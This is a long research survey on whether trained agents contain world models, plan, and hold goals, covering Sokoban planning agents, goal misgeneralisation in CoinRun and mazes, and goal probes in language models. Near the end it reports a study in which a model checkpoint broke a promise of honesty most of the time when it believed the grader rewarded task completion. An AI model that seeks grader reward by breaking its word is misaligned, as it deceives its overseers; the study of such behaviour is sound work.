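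Under these assumptions, an observer can estimate each transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The test gives the agent a choice between two goals that depend on the same uncertain event. Suppose the arena has a button that releases food with a probability of 0.7. The agent succeeds if it turns left first and then gets food on at most k of ten presses, or if it turns right first and then gets food on more than k. It can't influence the button, so the best it can do is pick the likelier option, and its first turn shows which one it picked.

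| k | Chance of food at most k times | Chance of food more than k times | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An observer who knows nothing about the button can raise k from 0 and watch for the switch. A perfect agent switches at 7, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10. Ten presses make a goal of depth 21, because each press counts as two subgoals (press the button, then get the right outcome) and the first turn counts as one more. By the formula, the error is at most about 0.14. An agent with δ = 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the limit rises to 0.20. With a hundred presses and a perfect agent, the limit falls to 0.05.

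For rare events, the limit on the error can be larger than the probability itself. If the button released food only 1% of the time, the error with ten presses could be as much as 3 percentage points. So an agent can be capable without having learned about unlikely outcomes.

At depth one, the formula divides by zero and sets no limit. Richens and colleagues prove separately that no other formula could set one. An agent whose goals concern only the next step needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If the left button gives food 70% of the time and the right one 40%, the agent should press the left one, and it should do the same if the figures are 7% and 4%. Its choices would also be optimal if both buttons worked equally well, at any probability from 0 to 1. So an observer can't narrow down any transition probability from the agent's choices, even if the agent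 is perfect at such goals.

### How far does the theorem reach?

The competence requirement is demanding because an agent that always fails at even one achievable goal has δ = 1, for which the formula sets no limit. The proof needs only a small set of goals for each transition, but they are unusual goals that in effect require the agent to judge which of two events is more probable. The blind agents accept only target points as goals, so the theorem does not imply that they have a predictive model.

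Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the estimates were still good. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. However, the researchers had built the agents to choose actions using an explicit predictive model. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but not that agents without a built-in model acquire one.

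*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that flips a coin at every either-or goal succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. The paper also shows that simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between getting food several times in a row and getting none several times in a row.

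The theorem also holds when the agent can't see the full state, even if every state looks the same to it. Such an agent can never find out where it is, but Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true state, which the agent can reach by moving at random for as long as necessary. It reasons only when making its first choice, and it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could be perfect without knowing the underlying world. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead show that an observer can recover a model of what the agent will observe, if the environment can be reset so that the same histories occur again.

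### Is a recoverable model a model inside the agent?

Working out the figure of 0.7 from an agent's choices does not show that the agent stores that figure. A huge table that listed the correct first move for every goal would satisfy the theorem. It would contain "right" for k = 6 and "left" for k = 7, but no probability. Li and colleagues decline to call the same sort of table for noughts and crosses a model of the game.

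Richens and colleagues accept much of this. They say the theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. They argue that anyone with the policy can calculate the transition probabilities without observing the environment, so training such an agent is at least as hard as learning those probabilities.

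They add that the model must also be encoded in the agent's activations, because the activations produce the policy. This is true only of the activations for many goals taken together. While the agent pursues a single goal, its activations need to encode only the answer for that goal, "left" or "right", so a probe for the probability itself might find nothing.

An advantage of the procedure over probes is that it isn't trained on examples from the environment, so it can't have learned the probabilities itself, as a probe might. But it depends on the agent choosing well. If an agent has learned how its world works but plans badly, its choices would give poor estimates, whereas a probe could still find the information.

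## Do agents trained without a planner learn to plan?

An observer may recover a model of the world from an agent's choices even if the agent never uses that model to plan ahead. Researchers have studied planning most closely in agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. These agents are model-free, meaning their designers gave them neither a learned simulator nor a procedure for searching through possible moves.

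### A game of irreversible pushes

A Sokoban level in these studies has 8 by 8 squares, with some walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent moves up, down, left or right. If it walks into a box, the box slides one square ahead, if that square is free. The agent can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and unless the corner is a target the level is lost. A badly placed box can also block the only way into a corridor that contains another box.

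The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, with a small penalty for every step. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target brings quick reward but can make the level unsolvable. The agent can't undo such a push later, so it benefits from working out the consequences first.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the agent that most later studies examine. Its recurrent memory is laid out like the board. Each of its three layers holds a set of numbers for every square and updates them mainly from the numbers at neighbouring squares, using the same weights for every square. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The design doesn't make the network compare moves, but the extra ticks give it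 time to do so.

After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty. It had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance dropped by 3.5% on levels with seven.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. An agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better when it has more time. To test whether extra time helped, they made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that it had more time to compute before the board changed. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network did not improve.

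The extra time may help simply because the memory starts out empty at the beginning of a level and may need a few ticks for its computations to settle. Bush and colleagues also suggest that complex learned heuristics might produce behaviour that only looks like planning. They therefore examined the internals of their own DRC agent, which solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

### Reading a plan square by square

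Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Unlike the usual definition, theirs does not require an explicit model, so the agent can predict consequences in some other way.

Before probing, the researchers hypothesised that the agent would plan with two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. The possible values of each are up, down, left, right and never. If the next push off a square will be to the right, six moves from now, the square's push label is already "right". The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after the episode had ended.

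Bush and colleagues trained linear probes of two sizes. The smaller reads the 32 activations that one layer holds for a single square and, with five possible answers, has 32 × 5 = 160 parameters. The larger reads a block of 3 by 3 squares and has 1,440. They trained both on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. For comparison, they trained probes of the same shape on the observation, which shows what is on each square. The table gives macro F1 scores for the agent's middle layer, calculated here by averaging the paper's scores for the five answers.

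| Fact about a square | Activations, 1 square | Observation, 1 square | Activations, 3 × 3 | Observation, 3 × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto it | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Next box push off it | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The single-square observation is an easy baseline to beat, because an observation of "empty floor" doesn't show where the boxes are. The agent's activations for the same square can include information from the rest of the board. Widening the probes' input to nine squares roughly doubled the baseline's scores but barely changed the scores for the agent's activations, so the network seems to store each fact at the square it concerns. Bush and colleagues also probed snapshots of the agent from the first fifth of its training and found that most of the information appeared during that period, which suggests that it came from training.

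When the researchers drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes had gaps or mistakes, mostly in the agent's own path when it was not pushing a box.

They also tested the rival hypothesis that the agent stores a list of its next moves. Probes trained to predict the action it would take one to ten steps later did only slightly better than the observation baseline, even though they read a whole layer and had 10,240 parameters. The agent seems to store where things will go, but not when they will go there.

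A high probe score does not establish that an agent plans. A probe could also score well on an agent that always pushed each box towards the nearest target, by decoding the direction of that target.

### What happens during the extra computation

If the arrows are a plan and extra time improves it, the arrows should become more accurate while the agent stands still. Bush and colleagues held the agent in place for the first five steps, or 15 ticks, of 1,000 episodes. The decoded plans matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well over those ticks.

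The researchers then built levels in which the obvious first move is a mistake. One box sits next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a reward at once but seals the corridor. The agent started right beside the first box, and they counted how many steps of waiting it needed to solve at least half the levels at each corridor length.

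| Corridor length (squares) | Steps of waiting needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

If the agent's memory only needed time to settle, it should take about the same time to do so whatever the corridor's length. In the examples the researchers drew, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When it reached the entrance, the agent's plan changed from pushing the first box onto the target to pushing it out of the way.

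The evidence that the agent evaluates plans comes mostly from individual examples. In some, the agent first routed two boxes to the same target, then reassigned one of them. In others, the researchers added a wall across a planned route, and the arrows changed to show a route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent sometimes switched to it and sometimes kept to the old one. Bush and colleagues chose or built these levels to make the plans easy to see, so we can't tell from them how often the agent corrects a bad plan.

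### Redirecting the agent

To test whether the agent follows the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues edited it. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. The choice concerns the agent's own path in 200 levels and a box's route in another 200. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

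| Layer edited | Agent's path | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors sometimes worked well, and their success at changing the agent's path varied widely from one set to another (the standard deviations were 33 to 38 percentage points). Disturbing the activations along the short route may be enough to make the agent avoid it. Random vectors almost never worked for boxes in the third layer, so those results are the most convincing.

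In another experiment, the agent attempted 200 levels with the blocked-corridor trap. It solved none of them without waiting and the vast majority when it waited. Bush and colleagues then gave it no extra time but edited the activations at the corridor's entrance to indicate that the agent would step into the corridor there. This let the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed. The edit didn't specify anything about the box, so the agent had to work out that the box should go elsewhere. This method worked well in the second layer, where edits that directly specified which way to push the box did no better than random vectors.

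### Tests on harder levels

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) were studying a DRC agent at the same time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* distinguishes having a plan from search, which means generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. The group set out to test for each separately.

Their probe for box movements predicted over 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead. They criticise Bush and colleagues for working with simple, handmade levels. This criticism is fair for Bush and colleagues' interventions, but their probe scores came from standard levels.

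Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the method of intervention. Adding the same vector every time may change too little in one state and too much in another, so they used

h′ = h + max(0, α − w·h) w / (w·w),

where h stands for the activations, w for the probe's weights and w·h for the probe's output before the edit. If the output is below α, this raises it to exactly α, and otherwise it changes nothing. They also set the outputs for the competing directions to zero.

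The researchers tested this on 24,000 data points from hard levels. Editing the box plan made the agent push the box in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. Many failures involved pushes that would have left the box stuck, which the agent tended to avoid. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. Avoiding pushes that leave the box stuck would make sense if the network checks its plans, but the researchers edited only one square, and conflicting information at the other squares may also have caused this behavior.

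Edits to the agent's own path succeeded only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the more generous count, which seems to conflict with the success rates above 90% in the first study. The levels may explain the difference, since an agent pushing a box has to go where the box's route takes it. In the first study's handmade levels the agent was walking freely, and the researchers also edited several squares at once.

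The second group also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most circles begin in the first five steps of a level. The decoded plan improved faster during circles than at matching times in other episodes (0.96 points of F1 per step compared with 0.60). That comparison is weak by itself, since the plans were worse when the circles began and had more room to improve. But forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equal period of waiting, the agent then followed the same route as it had after circling for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of the levels. The agent seems to have learned to circle to give itself more time to plan.

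Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the agent has a plan and acts on it. They also concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search. They could not find a value for each candidate plan in the activations, and the waiting time a level required did not match the amount of work that A*, a standard search algorithm, needs to solve it.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The agent's three layers have 32 channels each, and each channel holds one number per square. The researchers labelled 59 of the 96 channels "path channels". Many of these stand for a single direction. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means that a box or the agent will move right from that square.

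Stopping the path channels from carrying information from one update to the next lowered the agent's success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not explain the difference, because doing this to a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the success rate by 41.3%.

The network builds a route in roughly four stages:

1. It activates path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
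2. Learned weights extend each segment one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker weights let a segment turn when it can't continue straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a segment and erase it, which leaves room for an alternative.
4. Where two routes compete at the same square, the more active direction suppresses the other.

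In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one became inactive within about two steps. When the researchers deleted the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

On this account, the weights in the second stage extend routes, so strengthening them should let the network sustain longer ones. Multiplying them by 1.4 enabled an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer wall, to solve a 40-by-40 level. The researchers also found that the agent prefers short routes only because these tend to connect first, and they used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

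Editing the path channels directly changed the direction of a box 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than editing with the earlier probe did by the generous count. It changed the agent's own movements 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The probes had evidently given some weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. The detailed analysis covers one network, but the researchers found the same main components in four other separately trained networks.

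### Does this count as planning?

The agent plans by the behavioural definition of 2019. It also has a plan in the narrower sense of 2024, a decodable sequence of future actions that changes the agent's behaviour when edited. Evaluation is the difficult part of the definition that Bush and colleagues use. Their own evidence of evaluation was mostly examples, but the mechanism that erases blocked routes makes the case much stronger.

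Whether the network searches is harder to decide. It holds competing routes and selects among them, which the 2024 study had not been able to show. But it selects by activity, and usually ends up with the route that connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this activity to an estimate of value, but note that it does not account for the extra steps in a longer route. The network also has only part of a predictive model. The weights that extend a route encode how a move changes an object's position, and the negative values rule out moves into walls, but nobody has found the network representing a complete future board.

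A sceptic can therefore say that the agent learned rules for extending paths in Sokoban and nothing more general. The same weights hold these path-extending rules and the agent's knowledge of the game, so there is no separate planner that could be given the rules of a different game. The network also failed on large boards however long it waited. When Taufeeque and colleagues adapted it to larger boards in 2024, it solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but none from 16 by 16 upwards, whereas an ordinary search program would solve them given more time.

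I think the sceptic is right about generality but that this is a poor reason to deny that the agent plans. Route-finding programs also work by extending paths, and this network does so anew on each board, abandons routes that fail and acts on the result. It handled extra boxes and formed routes on boards from which the researchers had removed the agent. A shortcut tied to the training levels would probably have failed some of these tests.

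The evidence that the agent plans is also much stronger than a high probe score alone would be. The researchers knew from the agent's behaviour that extra time helped, and they had specified what a plan should look like before they trained the probes. The decoded plan then improved during the extra time, and in the corridor levels, editing the plan could replace the extra time. Each of these results might have another explanation, including the ways interventions can mislead, but it is hard to think of one that explains them all.

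Decoding a future action and intervening on it can be weaker evidence of planning in other settings. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a probe that predicts which animal a language model will mention in the next sentence of a story. The researchers then intervened to test whether the model used the information the probe had found, but they still thought it unlikely that the model was planning in this case.

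### Other networks and other games

A memory laid out like the board makes routes especially easy to draw, so it matters whether other networks draw them too. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a DRC agent with nine layers and only one tick per move, which is closer to an ordinary recurrent network. It solved an extra 5.3% of medium-difficulty levels when given five steps to wait. A one-layer version with nine ticks gained only 0.8%, though its decoded plans also improved with time.

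They also tested a ResNet, a common type of image network, which has no memory and so can't continue a plan from one move to the next. The plans decoded from it instead became more accurate from layer to layer, up to a point, and interventions worked best in the first layer. This evidence is preliminary, and the ResNet still keeps a grid of activations that matches the board.

There is much less evidence outside Sokoban. Bush and colleagues report preliminary probing results for a DRC agent in Mini PacMan, another grid-based game. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses probes to study a driving agent's own plans and its predictions about surrounding vehicles, but it doesn't repeat the Sokoban experiments. Nobody seems to have run the full sequence of tests in a different game.

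The closest thing to a replication in 2026 came from AI systems. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them to find out whether it formed internal plans. Chung also co-wrote the original study. The research agents had no internet access and did not receive the original study's findings, which Du and Chung had divided into 11 parts. Over three runs, the research agents recovered an average of 8.33 parts, or 75.8%.

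The research agents did best at finding decodable plans and less well at interventions, and they missed that the network plans both forwards and backwards. The 2025 paper may have been in the training data of their underlying language models, although other research systems built on some of the same models recovered no more than 19.2%. Since the research agents examined the same kind of network in the same game, their success supports the original findings but doesn't show that they hold for other kinds of network or other games.

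## Can an agent's goal be read from its internal activity?

Researchers use the word "goal" for several different things, and evidence for one is not always evidence for another. Bush and colleagues decoded plans from a Sokoban agent, and these plans usually led to boxes on targets, which is also what the agent's training had rewarded. The plans may therefore show that putting boxes on targets is the agent's goal in one sense of the word but not in another.

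### Four things called a goal

Suppose designers train an agent to find cheese in a maze. People might call any of these its goal:

| What "goal" can mean | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 10 points for reaching the cheese | Read the training code |
| Instruction | "Go to the cheese", given as an input | Read the input |
| Behavioural goal, the outcome that behaviour tends towards | Ending up in the top right corner | Change the maze and watch |
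| Internal goal variable, which steers behaviour | Activations that determine where the agent heads | Edit the activations and watch |

The training reward is weak evidence of what the trained agent will do in new conditions. Once training stops, the agent can keep running through mazes without any reward. Designers also choose an agent's instructions, such as the goals given to the XLand agents, and the agent may not follow them. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) point out that in any experiment, the subject's preferences may differ from those implied by the experimenter's reward.

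### Does the rat press the lever because it wants the food?

Outcome devaluation is a standard test in animal research of whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. Bouton (2021) describes the procedure in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, in a separate phase without lever pressing, it gets pellets followed by an injection that makes it sick, so it becomes averse to them. Finally, the rat can press the lever again, but pressing no longer produces anything.

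If the rat now presses less than a control group, its pressing was goal-directed, because it depended on the rat expecting and wanting a pellet. If it presses just as much, the pressing was a habit triggered by the lever or the surroundings, even though the rat would refuse the pellet.

The control group gets the same pellets and injections, but on separate days, in case the injections alone make rats less active. The final test withholds the pellets because otherwise the rat could learn during the test that pressing now brings something unpleasant, and even a habit would fade.

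Long practice doesn't always turn a goal-directed action into a habit. In experiments by Bouton's laboratory, rats could earn pellets by pressing a lever only while a 30-second tone was on, and about half the tones brought no pellets. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once the pellets had lost their appeal, a sign that the action was still goal-directed. When every tone brought at least one pellet, a habit developed. Habits can also become goal-directed again after a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward, so the test measures an action under particular conditions rather than a fixed trait of the rat.

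### What would the same test look like for an agent?

According to the review *Predictive representations* (2024), researchers have modelled goal-directed control as model-based and habit as model-free. This suggests how reinforcement-learning agents might behave in the following test. We train an agent to press a button that releases food. We then place the agent beside some food, with no button in sight, and penalise it for touching the food until it stays away. Finally, we return the agent to the button, switch off learning and see whether it still presses.

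A PPO agent would probably keep pressing the button, because nothing in the algorithm connects the button with the food's new value. Training beside the food could still change the agent's behaviour at the button by accident, since the same network controls its behaviour in both places. Dreamer-v3's learned simulator could predict that pressing leads to food and that food now brings a penalty. But its policy chooses the moves, so the agent might keep pressing until the policy had trained on simulated sequences that included the button.

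Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a more thorough version for studying compulsive behaviour. They would train two identical copies of an agent, one briefly and one at length, then devalue the outcome and test both without feedback. They would also check whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome, since an agent that keeps responding after devaluation may never have learned what its response earns.

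They warn that behaviour alone would reveal little, because an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways. They would also silence the network's direct pathway from cue to response. If the agent then stopped working for the worthless outcome, a strong habit had been overriding its knowledge. If it carried on, its goal-directed control was probably weak. The test works only if the agent's habitual and goal-directed components can be told apart. The experiment is still a proposal and has no results yet.

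### Coins at the end of the level

A simpler test is to move the rewarded object. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was placed at random.

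The agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

In every training level, running to the right end earned the same reward as going for the coin, so the reward did not favor either behavior. Neither the training scores nor scores on new levels from the same generator could have revealed the problem.

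Getting the coin on the altered levels doesn't necessarily show that an agent was aiming for it, because the coin is often in the way of an agent that just moves right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right, without any input from the screen, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have scored slightly higher because it was better at staying alive. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

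Armstrong and colleagues tested a remedy developed by a company that employed some of them. An agent trained with the remedy got the coin in 71.70% of levels, so the standard agent was missing many coins it could have reached.

The agents may not have ignored the coin completely. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible, and their agents missed it less often. The agents were also much more likely to go for the coin when it was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a level.

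### Which wrong goal did the agent learn?

The coin agent's behaviour fits both "run to the right" and "head for the wall at the end". To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and each time ran through it and kept going, which fits "run to the right" better.

The agent's value estimate suggested a different answer. It was highest just before the wall and didn't discernibly change when a coin was present. Someone who treated this estimate as the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall or return to it. PPO uses the estimate to train the policy, but the policy doesn't use it to choose moves, so an internal quantity can look like a goal without determining what the agent does.

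In two other experiments, Langosco and colleagues changed the objects in a maze. They trained one agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory.

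To distinguish a wrong goal from mere failure, the researchers compared two explanations of an agent's path through a grid: it was heading for a particular square, or it was following fixed reflexes to whatever lay directly ahead. They tested this on paths they had scripted. For a path that led to the goal's old position, the first explanation made the path about eight million times as probable as the second did. For a path that mostly wandered at random, the reflex explanation fit better. The method works only if the true goal is on the researchers' list of candidates, and they say it soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

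### Finding the cheese inside a network

Langosco and colleagues also trained 15 agents to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in an area at the top right, and the size of that area varied between agents. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the agent trained with the cheese within the top right 5 by 5 squares. This agent has about 3.5 million parameters and no memory, and it sees the whole maze as a small image.

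When the cheese could be anywhere, this agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be that accurate. A simple statistical model was 82.4% accurate using only three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the decision square to the cheese in a straight line, and from the decision square to the cheese along the path.

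Mini and colleagues then looked for activations in the network that tracked the cheese's location. About halfway through its layers, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. They plotted these grids for mazes with the cheese in different places. In 11 channels, they could see high values wherever the cheese was.

To check that the network used these channels, they replaced the activations in all 11 with those from another maze. If the channels matter only because they indicate the cheese's position, the swap should have little effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was somewhere else.

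A new cheese position doesn't always require a different move, and the agent often ignores distant cheese, so the 40% is compatible with the channels controlling the agent. The 11% is evidence that the channels also carry information other than the cheese's position, as Mini and colleagues acknowledge.

### Sending the agent to cheese that is not there

Mini and colleagues set one activation in one of the cheese channels to a high value and left the other 32,767 activations in that layer unchanged. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited position.

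Editing the channels did not always redirect the agent. It was harder to redirect to places far from its usual route to the top right corner, and in larger mazes. To measure this, the researchers removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities the agent gave to each move on the direct path from the start to that square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

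Those figures are probabilities per move, not success rates. An agent that gave each correct move a probability of 0.647 would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1% of the time (0.647¹⁰ ≈ 0.013). On real paths the probability varies, because the right move is nearly certain in corridors but less so at junctions. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

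They also tried a less targeted intervention. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference between the two sets of activations, which they call the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the agent away.

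Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal. The channels do help to steer the agent, but most of these results could be explained equally well if the channels represented where the cheese is rather than what the agent is after. An edit that signals cheese in an empty corner should attract any agent that likes cheese. The researchers also found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as preventing the network from seeing the cheese. If the vector controlled how strongly the cheese attracts the agent, adding it should increase the attraction, unless the attraction was already at its limit.

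A clearer test would change how the agent responds to the cheese without changing where the cheese appears to be. For example, an edit might make the agent avoid cheese it can still locate, or treat a gem as it used to treat cheese.

### Reading goals from language models

More recent studies have looked for goals in language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in mazes drawn as text. The model was given its goal as an instruction, and its prompt contained the whole maze.

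The researchers trained probes to identify what was on each square from the model's activations before it had reasoned about its move. On 11 by 11 mazes, a probe with a hidden layer was 75.7% accurate, and a linear probe was 39.1% accurate. The hidden-layer probe rarely missed the goal square, but it also marked several neighbouring squares as the goal. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was, on average, less than two squares from the real one, even in the largest mazes.

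Next, they asked whether the model's moves made sense on the map that the probe had decoded. On average, 82.5% of its moves were the best available on that map, but about 87% were the best available in the real maze. The decoded map was therefore a slightly worse guide to the model's behaviour than the maze itself, so the 82.5% figure isn't good evidence that the model acts on the map. The moves fit better when the researchers allowed up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing that many positions makes more moves count as correct whatever the model represents.

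Arghal and colleagues also decoded the model's next moves. After the model had reasoned, a probe predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Using activations from before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Their random baseline is easy to beat, since paths to a goal often repeat the same move, and a probe could exploit this without decoding a plan.

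The intervention results were weaker than those for the maze network. The researchers copied activations from a run with the goal or the agent in a different place. Doing this in one layer, at the text positions where their probes had worked, had no effect. Doing it in every layer at once changed the model's moves, but only at the text positions of the maze itself or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model computes about the maze is not very different from showing it another maze. The probes could read the goal's position, but this study does not show that the model uses the information they found.

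The model also departed from its instructions. Some mazes contained a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the key 17% of the time, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had the key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games.

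A network can also represent another agent's goal. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a network trained on records of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world. The records had no subgoal labels, but linear probes could read the subgoals from the network's activations. Knowing where an agent is heading helps to predict its next move, so this result does not show that the network itself was pursuing those subgoals.

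### Changing what a model believes will earn reward

The closest recent counterpart to outcome devaluation changes a model's beliefs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to seek reward from the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks reward behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers want.

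The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of made-up documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the opposite. They used training rather than a prompt because a model might disbelieve a prompt or recognise it as a test. Both copies then received a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

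Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

In a devaluation test, researchers make an outcome worthless and check whether the agent stops the action that produces it. This experiment keeps the grader's approval just as valuable but changes which action should earn it. A habit would continue unchanged in both cases. The late version changed its behaviour to match the new belief, which is better evidence of a goal than finding the word "grader" in its activations with a probe would be.

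The documents may have changed more than the model's belief about the grader. They also made honesty more prominent, and Højmark and colleagues suspect this is why both copies of the early version broke fewer promises than before. But the two sets of documents matched each other, so general effects like this should largely cancel out. The researchers also ran comparisons between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, on matters of coding style. The model became more sensitive to the grader during training, while its sensitivity in the other comparisons changed relatively little.

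### One goal or several tendencies?

The argument for saying that these agents have goals is that doing so predicts how they behave in new places. The coin agent got past obstacles it had never met and reached the right-hand side. The maze agent found its way to imaginary cheese by a route that suited the maze it was in. A memorised list of moves would not explain either result. A single edit also changed the maze agent's destination, and it could still get there.

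Mini and colleagues interpret their network as having several goals that depend on context, but the statistics from the decision squares are not enough on their own to show this. An agent with one consistent set of preferences, which liked both cheese and corners but disliked long walks, would also go to the cheese when it was near and to the corner when the cheese was not near.

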